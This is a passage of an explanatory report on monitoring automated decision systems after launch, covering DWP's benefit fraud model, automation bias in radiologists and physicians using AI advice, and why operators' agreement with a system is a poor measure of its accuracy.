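# Monitoring automated decision systems after launch without relying on their operators' judgement

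## Automated decisions, the people who act on them, and checks after launch

An automated decision system is software whose prediction, score or recommendation makes or influences a decision about a case. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, banks use them to score loan applications, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions. Officers still made the final decision. Many systems work this way, passing their output to an operator, the person who acts on it, for example by recalling a patient, refusing a loan or asking a claimant for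 more documents.

Post-launch monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system's performance and effects once it is in real use. Operators' decisions are usually the most plentiful data and the easiest to collect, but relying on them causes much of the difficulty of monitoring.

### One request, from score to record

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the financial year 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total. Since May 2022 it has used a machine learning model to screen the requests for fraud. In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for parliament, describes the steps a request goes through. DWP's *Universal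 Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a public register of algorithms, adds some technical detail.

The model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances, uses the data in the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability passes a set threshold, the request goes to a caseworker, who is the operator in this example, and DWP withholds the money until the caseworker responds. The caseworker reviews the relevant information, may ask the claimant for further evidence, and then approves or declines the request. The decision enters the record, which DWP feeds back into the model. Requests that neither the model nor any other fraud control flags usually go through the same day.

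A flag here means a closer look before payment. In an answer to a member of parliament, published by the UK Parliament as *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A legitimate claimant who is flagged faces extra paperwork and a median delay of one day.

The end of the chain matters most for monitoring. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the register entry, counts a flag as correct if the caseworker then refuses payment. This makes the operator the reference standard, the source treated as the truth when marking a prediction right or wrong, so a mistaken refusal counts in the model's favour just as a sound one does.

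### Counting hits and misses

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people request an advance, that 200 of the requests are fraudulent, and that the model flags 500.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 100 out of 500, or 20%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, here 9,400 out of 9,500, or about 99%, but a model that flagged nothing would still score 98%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, here 100 out of 200, so the model misses half the fraud.

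Reviews of flagged requests can fill in only the top row. The row beneath it requires checks of requests that the model let through, and DWP does some of these. It sends caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests combined with a random sample of high-risk ones. In 2024–25 the rate of confirmed fraud among flagged requests was 2.9 times the rate in the combined sample. DWP describes the two parts as combined "in equal proportions". Presumably it drew the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results afterwards, because an unweighted sample made up half of high-risk requests would have at least half their fraud rate, and the ratio could not go above 2.

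Either way, the ratio of PPV to the background rate doesn't show how high either figure is. A PPV of 29% against a background rate of 10% gives 2.9, and so does 2.9% against 1%. Sensitivity, the share of fraudulent requests that the system flags, is even harder to establish. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), that caseworkers had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, puts that at less than 0.2% of requests a year. But Schofield also wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of requests are fraudulent, and infers the level from its wider fraud statistics. There is therefore no firm total of fraudulent requests to compare with the 7,000 refusals.

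### Whose performance?

The table describes the system alone, but claimants face the system and the caseworker together, and the figures for the two combined are different. Suppose caseworkers refuse 80 of the 100 fraudulent requests that the system flags and wrongly refuse 40 of the 400 legitimate ones. Together, the system and the caseworkers stop 80 of the 200 frauds, a sensitivity of 40%, and two thirds of the refusals are correct. If the department treated every refusal as proof that the flag was correct, it would count 120 correct flags out of 500 and report a PPV of 24%, when the system's true PPV is 20%. If caseworkers refused every flagged request, the reported PPV would be 100%.

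In this set-up, the caseworker and the model together cannot catch more fraud than the model alone, because the caseworker never sees unflagged requests. The caseworker does reduce wrongful refusals of legitimate claimants to 40, from the 400 there would be if every flag led to a refusal. By contrast, when a radiologist reads every scan, the radiologist and the model together may do better or worse than either would alone. According to EDPS, one flawed assumption behind human oversight is that a person and a machine together must outperform either alone, when the combination can compound the weaknesses of each.

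The baseline for judging whether the system helps is the operator's performance without it, and that baseline is easy to lose. Before DWP had the model and its other data-driven checks, it required Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Once an office has dropped its old procedure, it can compare the new one only with measurements made while the old one was in use.

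### Why testing before launch is not enough

A developer can calculate PPV and sensitivity on past cases before launch, but the results may not hold over time or in other settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. They list six things to monitor after launch. Two bear directly on systems with an operator: whether the system still functions as intended, and how it works for the people who use it.

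Drift is change after launch that makes earlier test results a poor guide, and it can happen even when nobody alters the software. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, divide its causes in hospitals into changes in the inputs, changes in how common the outcome is, and changes in the link between the inputs and the outcome. COVID-19 changed the inputs to an algorithm that used respiratory rate, how patients arrived and other data to predict which emergency patients would need admission, and the algorithm's accuracy dropped. New guidelines for treating low blood pressure would change the link, because the same medication history would then be followed by different blood pressure than before.

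In a benefits office, the causes can be mundane. A redesigned form may lead people to describe their rent differently. After a software update, a field that used to arrive blank may arrive as a zero. Fraudsters may learn which answers attract attention. Caseworkers with a backlog may start declining borderline requests they would once have queried, which raises the recorded PPV even though neither the model nor the amount of fraud has changed.

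PPV also depends on how common fraud is. If fraud in the table's example halved to 100 requests in 10,000, and the model were still as good at telling fraudulent requests from legitimate ones, it would flag 50 fraudulent requests and about 404 legitimate ones, and PPV would fall from 20% to 11%. Something like this may have happened to the advances model. Schofield gives DWP's estimate of advances fraud as £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, so fraud probably fell but may not have.

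In 2024–25, DWP's model was 2.8 times as likely to flag requests from people aged 55 to 65 as from those aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers were 42% less likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests than the younger group's. DWP concluded that the model was less effective than expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that more careful testing before launch is not enough. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, analyses the model's results. The city first ran the model on recent applications and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality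 almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. The city reweighted the training data, which nearly eliminated the gap, and began a live pilot in June 2023.

In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them justified, but the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the city shelved it that November. The training data may partly explain the increase, since more than half the cases in it were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff working by hand had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low as a result, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Because the pilot replaced manual screening entirely, the city could not compare the model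 with its own staff side by side.

### The operator as yardstick

Measurement therefore has to continue after launch, but operators' decisions and actions can distort it. Operators usually see the output before they decide, and people tend to follow an automated output even against other evidence (automation bias), so their agreement may reflect the system's influence rather than its accuracy. Their actions can also change the outcome. For example, a nurse who rightly heeds a warning of low blood pressure and prevents it leaves a record in which the warning looks like a false alarm. When people examine only the cases the system selects, its misses go unrecorded. Having conscientious, skilled operators does not solve these problems.

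### Three meanings of "independent"

The usual proposed remedy is independent monitoring, but "independent" covers three properties, and a check can have one without the others.

One is blindness, which means the reviewer has not seen the system's output for the case. DWP's caseworkers come close to this. DWP does not give them a risk score or tell them that the model made the referral, and the control cases mixed in with the flagged ones make it harder to guess, though they do know that something caused the request to reach them. Their decisions are still a poor independent record of fraud, because outside the control sample the model's flags largely determine which requests they see. They also work for the department that built and runs the model.

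Another is independence of the outcome, which means that the output did not affect the recorded result or which cases have one. For example, a bank might run a new credit score over loans it made before the score existed and count how many borrowers repaid. The score cannot have influenced repayment, but the bank is still checking its own product, and its analysts may see the scores and repayments together.

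Outcomes that clean are hard to get from a live system. DWP's annual estimate of fraud and error partly provides them. According to the NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department bases the estimate on statistical samples of benefits that made up 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26, so a claim can be examined without a high risk score. But the estimate covers money that DWP has paid, so it leaves out requests that a caseworker refused after a flag.

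Finally, organisational independence means that the checker does not answer to the people who built or use the system. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into whether the advances model disadvantaged certain nationalities. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) closed the matter with no further action. It lists as evidence data and assurances from DWP, an onsite visit, DWP's fairness assessment and material from other public bodies, but no fresh reviews of claims, blind or otherwise.

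DWP assured the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but a model can still single out a group through other data that correlate with nationality. By DWP's own figures, the model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. Caseworkers refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. Those refusals are the fairness assessment's only measure of whether the flags were right, and DWP's own staff made them on cases the model had selected.

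## Why operators over-rely on a system's output

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output, for example when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow on her scan. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when the radiologist passes over a tumour that the software did not mark. Either error counts as automation bias only if the operator had evidence against the output or could have got it, so a caseworker who mistakenly pays a fraudulent claim backed by perfect forgeries is not showing automation bias.

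Operators can make errors of omission only if they see the cases that the system does not flag. A radiologist who reads every scan sees these cases, but DWP's caseworkers mostly do not.

### Attention and the cost of checking

Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained both as effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The operator does the manual work, which would otherwise not get done, and leaves the automated task to the machine.

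That can be a sensible choice. Engineers' models of how people supervise machines, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, assume that the chance of someone processing a piece of information depends on its expected value and on the cost of getting it. In a simple version, checking an output is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the check would reveal an error, L is the loss from an error that slips through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the error if there is one, and an uncaught error takes 200 minutes to put right. Checking then pays if more than 2.5% of outputs are wrong. An operator should check a system that errs in 5% of cases and may as well trust one that errs in 1%. But the operator may not be the one who bears the loss. A caseworker who skips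 the check saves five minutes, while a claimant wrongly refused an advance goes without the money.

Reliable systems have a low p, and a heavy workload raises c. Experiments support the effect of reliability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to complacency, describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. If operators were only skipping checks to save effort, an unreliable aid should have made them check almost everything and do about as well as without it. Because they did worse, the aid apparently also impaired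 their detection in some other way.

People who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use also tend to underestimate the chance of failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. The article cites studies in which people could not stay effectively attentive for hours and got worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they watched. An operator who has stopped checking also stops finding the errors that would correct the low estimate.

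According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. These conditions often occur together in medicine. The article adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

Operators' over-reliance on a reliable system is not a reason to prefer a less reliable one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system errs in 10% of 10,000 cases and operators catch 60% of the errors, leaving 400 uncaught. If a better system errs in 2% of cases and operators catch only 20% of the errors, 160 remain. The public is better off with the better system, but its operators correct 40 errors rather than 600 and are a much weaker safeguard against a sudden fault.

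### Radiologists and wrong prompts

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

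| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap reflects both how much right suggestions helped and how much wrong ones hurt. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the readings had no clinical consequences and that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but if the attention account is right, readers would catch a smaller share of them.

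A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied errors of omission using a commercial mammography tool. The study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, and *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the trade news site AuntMinnie, reports its results. Ten readers assessed a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the tool's prompts. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 40 cancers, 14 of which the tool had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

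Eye tracking showed only a slight change in how readers looked at these scans. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds rather than 0.56. Both differences are statistically significant but seem small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Perhaps readers looked at the tumour almost as much as before and took the missing prompt as a sign that it was harmless, but we can't tell from averages over a whole scan.

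False alarms did not have this harmful effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. On one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided, and two did so with the tool. The tool's three prompts on that scan had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. These effects may differ in size in ordinary screening, since there were only ten readers, all of them did the unaided round first, and the set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

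False alarms from software can sway less experienced radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with commercial software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans included a false finding by the software. On those scans, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that the flagged vessel had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its false finding. The three most experienced radiologists gave that answer in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software.

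The software also helped the inexperienced readers, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Readers at every level worked faster with it. Many of them told the researchers that a commercial product must have been tuned for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. That attitude would explain errors of omission like those in the Nottingham study.

Missing marks misled readers more than false alarms did, perhaps because they take more effort to check. A reader can check a mark by looking at the marked spot, but when there is no mark, checking means reading the whole scan again. Checking a suggested category for the whole image, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, takes about as much work as choosing the category from scratch.

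Radiologists can make all these errors and still do better overall with the software. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, Swedish researchers randomly assigned some 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and software, so radiologists may still have missed some cancers because of automation bias, despite the net gain.

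### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose rather than a mark on a scan. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested how doctors respond when that diagnosis is wrong. The researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

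Physicians given the sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The flawed set contained errors in only half the cases, so physicians who read the flawed advice on those cases presumably lost more points than the average suggests.

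In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Among residents in their first three years, 77.3% of decisions about what to do next were right when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was deliberately wrong. For residents in their last two years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The senior residents seem to have noticed the bad estimates, because their median confidence in the AI dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the juniors' dropped only from 4 to 3. The cases were invented, and a wrong estimate may be easier to spot with a written description than with an image.

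An operator who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that separates this kind of agreement from following the system. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while a diagnostic assistant listened. Its suggestions were randomly either shown to the doctor or hidden. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when it was shown and 38.8% when it was hidden.

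So doctors often made the assistant's mistake without seeing its suggestion, probably because the same cases mislead both. Only the difference of 17 points can be due to seeing the suggestion, and with so few consultations it could be chance (P = 0.09). Seeing the suggestions also improved the doctors' results overall, with the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without the suggestions. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

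People may be no more likely to accept bad advice from a machine than from another person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally with either label. If so, a colleague's opinion can bias a second reading just as a system's output can.

### Operators who go their own way

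Some operators resist wrong outputs well. The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of harm to the children. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros in place of records, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

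De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers saw and did. Workers paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports. But they did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all reports that showed the label on screen, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

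The pattern was clearer when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others. The call workers had evidently noticed signs of real risk that the displayed score didn't reflect. When the tool overstated the risk, the difference was clear only in the highest score band.

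The errors behind these results were often small, and they were miscalculations of the tool's own score rather than correctly calculated scores that predicted badly. Workers still investigated most of the reports that carried the label by mistake, though nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated without it. They also may not have noticed any errors. If they gave some weight to the score and some to the family's records, which held the correct values, their decisions would have matched the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Workers could therefore make better decisions than the tool recommended without anyone learning that it was faulty, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have spotted the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs.

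Operators can also rely too little on a system because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement even when the algorithm is more accurate. In the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake, and knowingly gave up some accuracy for some control over its output.

Kahn and colleagues measured how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, members of the public followed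 its advice to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice.

Physicians, too, may leave good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave a randomly chosen half of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4. The median score for reasoning through difficult cases was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access scored lower than the model alone, but they may have distrusted it, asked it the wrong questions or stuck to their first impressions.

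Operators can show selective adherence, which means they follow an output when it fits what they already believe about a person or group and override it when it doesn't. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. Judges in Maryland tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Neither pattern proves a motive, since a judge may know things about a defendant that the score leaves out.

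In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) concludes from this kind of research that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are usually wrong about when to depart from it and apply it with racial bias. The Allegheny figures are an exception, because the rise in investigations of high-scoring reports was only slightly sharper for white children than for black children and did not vary with how poor the neighbourhood was.

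A large trial in two Chinese hospitals found no evidence of automation bias in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. If the 111 specialists had been copying from these reports, their notes should have looked different from their notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. A classifier did no better than chance at telling the notes apart (P = 0.81), and there were no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

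This finding is less compelling than Tao and colleagues claim as evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. Reviewers found that the reports and the specialists' notes disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases, although many notes were blank. When a chatbot mostly reaches the diagnosis that the specialist would have reached anyway, copying it hardly changes the overall pattern of notes, even if one copied diagnosis in fifty is wrong. The trial also included no deliberate errors. The finding does show that a chatbot's report does not necessarily change the overall pattern of a specialist's notes, even in consultations lasting three or four minutes.

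### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that some operators have more information besides the system's output. Allegheny's call workers had heard the caller, and they could open the family's records and find the facts that the tool had got wrong. The Chinese specialists had the patient in front of them. A radiologist reading a mammogram has the same image as the software and often little else, so is less likely to reject a wrong prompt. De-Arteaga and colleagues count access to the records among the main reasons for their results.

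Information is little use to operators if it takes too long to consult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An operator can easily check an output against a family's history on a second screen, but checking a confidently worded paragraph about a rare disease takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

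Over-reliance may also depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and fault-finding, where a correct answer exists and an expert could in principle know it, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as whether a defendant will appear in court. Any forecaster gets many of those forecasts wrong, so operators keep seeing the algorithm fail. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the error may not come to light for years, and until then it gives the radiologist no reason to trust the software less.

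The call workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and nobody knows whether later recruits would do as well. Experienced staff may also lose skills. In four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards, according to Sánchez. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after and had no control group, so a different mix of patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, operators who resist a system's wrong outputs in its first year may do so less often by its fifth.

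### Remedies aimed at the operator

Organisations usually respond to automation bias by trying to make operators more careful. Training is the most common proposal, but there is little evidence that it works. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

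Skill at the task itself seems to be more protective. In each of the three radiology experiments that compared levels of experience, senior readers were less swayed by wrong outputs than junior ones. The groups were small, with only three readers at each level in the study by Kim and colleagues, and they differed in more than experience. Kahn and colleagues say the West Point cadets' trust was better calibrated partly because of their education, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds, before any advice, they got 77% right, compared with 52% for the public.

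Explanations are supposed to let operators see for themselves where a system has gone wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without help, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help, and the other two made no significant difference.

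The gain from step-by-step reasoning is real, but it apparently did not come from radiologists catching the model's errors. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation did so 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether any explanation given was correct. With the ranked list, the figure was 63% or 80%. These comparisons are rough because the model got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each format, and the cases differed between formats. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they looked only at cases that the model got right in every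 format or wrong in every format.

A warning about the particular case may help more than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average assessment by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

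The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them worked. If the traffic light worked, it did so by flagging recommendations for physicians to doubt, which made them depend on a second automated output. The light would help least when all the models make the same mistake.

Making people answer for their decisions should encourage them to check the system's output. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use algorithms, reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. But the effect depends largely on what they are accountable for. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only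 for dropping a report with the mandatory label. A rule like that makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it, although the county's workers still overrode a third of those labels.

The remaining idea is to have operators record a judgement before they see the output. An operator who has already examined the case can't use the output as a substitute for examining it. Kahn and colleagues used this order, and their participants rarely switched to wrong answers. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the software's marks first, and the inexperienced readers followed many of those marks. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way, and neither compared the two orders on the same task. Judging first gives up any time that the software would save on the first look. People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it when the system is right, as some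 of the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues may have done.

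## What operators' agreement and overrides say about accuracy

Operators' agreement with a system can stay high while its accuracy falls, because an operator who follows the system without checking agrees with it whether it is right or wrong. An organisation that wants to know whether its system still works can still start by counting how often operators agree with it. The figure is easy to calculate because the system's output and the operator's decision are usually both on file already.

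### A simple model of agreement

Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer. The system is right in a share p of cases, and operators working unaided would be right in a share q. Operators adopt the system's output without an independent judgement in a share d of cases, called the deference rate. In the rest they judge for themselves, and they are no more likely to err when the system is wrong than when it is right.

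When operators defer, they always agree with the system. When they judge for themselves, they agree with it if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The rate of agreement, A, is therefore

A = d + (1 − d)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

| System's accuracy (p) | Operators' accuracy (q) | Deference rate (d) | Agreement (A) |
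|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0% | 74.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 92.2% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 89.8% |
| 70% | 90% | 77% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 80% | 0% | 77.0% |

If operators are 90% accurate and defer to the system in 70% of cases, a fall in the system's accuracy from 80% to 70% lowers agreement by only 2.4 points, from 92.2% to 89.8%. If deference also rises to 77%, agreement stays at 92.2%. Even a system that guesses at random gets 92% agreement if operators defer to it in 84% of cases.

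Each point of accuracy that the system loses lowers agreement by (1 − d)(2q − 1) points, here 0.24. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in agreement from 92.2% to 89.8% at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation would need about 2,200 cases from before the change and as many from after it. If it knew the true answers, it could measure accuracy directly and would need only about 290 cases from each period.

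The model is only illustrative because real operators don't defer at a fixed rate. In Allegheny County, call workers followed their tool less often when it had understated a family's risk. When operators behave like this, agreement follows accuracy more closely than the formula implies.

### Errors in common

Assuming independent errors also makes agreement look like a better measure of accuracy than it is. A blurred scan or an ambiguous form is hard for both the system and the operator, so they tend to fail on the same cases. If both are wrong in a share s of cases, they agree in a share p + q − 1 + 2s when the operator never defers. With p at 80% and q at 90%, independent errors make s 2% and agreement 74%. If the system is also wrong in every case that the operator gets wrong, s is 10% and agreement is 90%. If the operator then defers in 70% of cases, agreement rises to 97%, even though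 the system is wrong in one case in five.

In simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues ran, doctors often made the same mistake as the diagnostic assistant without having seen its suggestion.

Training can add to the overlap. If DWP's caseworkers habitually refused some kind of legitimate request, a model trained on past outcomes could learn to flag such requests, and caseworkers would keep confirming the flags.

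An experiment with knee X-rays shows how errors in the training labels can make both a system and the people who follow it look more accurate than they are. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 images, with and without software. The images came from a public archive, and the software was trained on that archive's labels. When the students' answers were marked against the same labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without the software to 65.3% with it.

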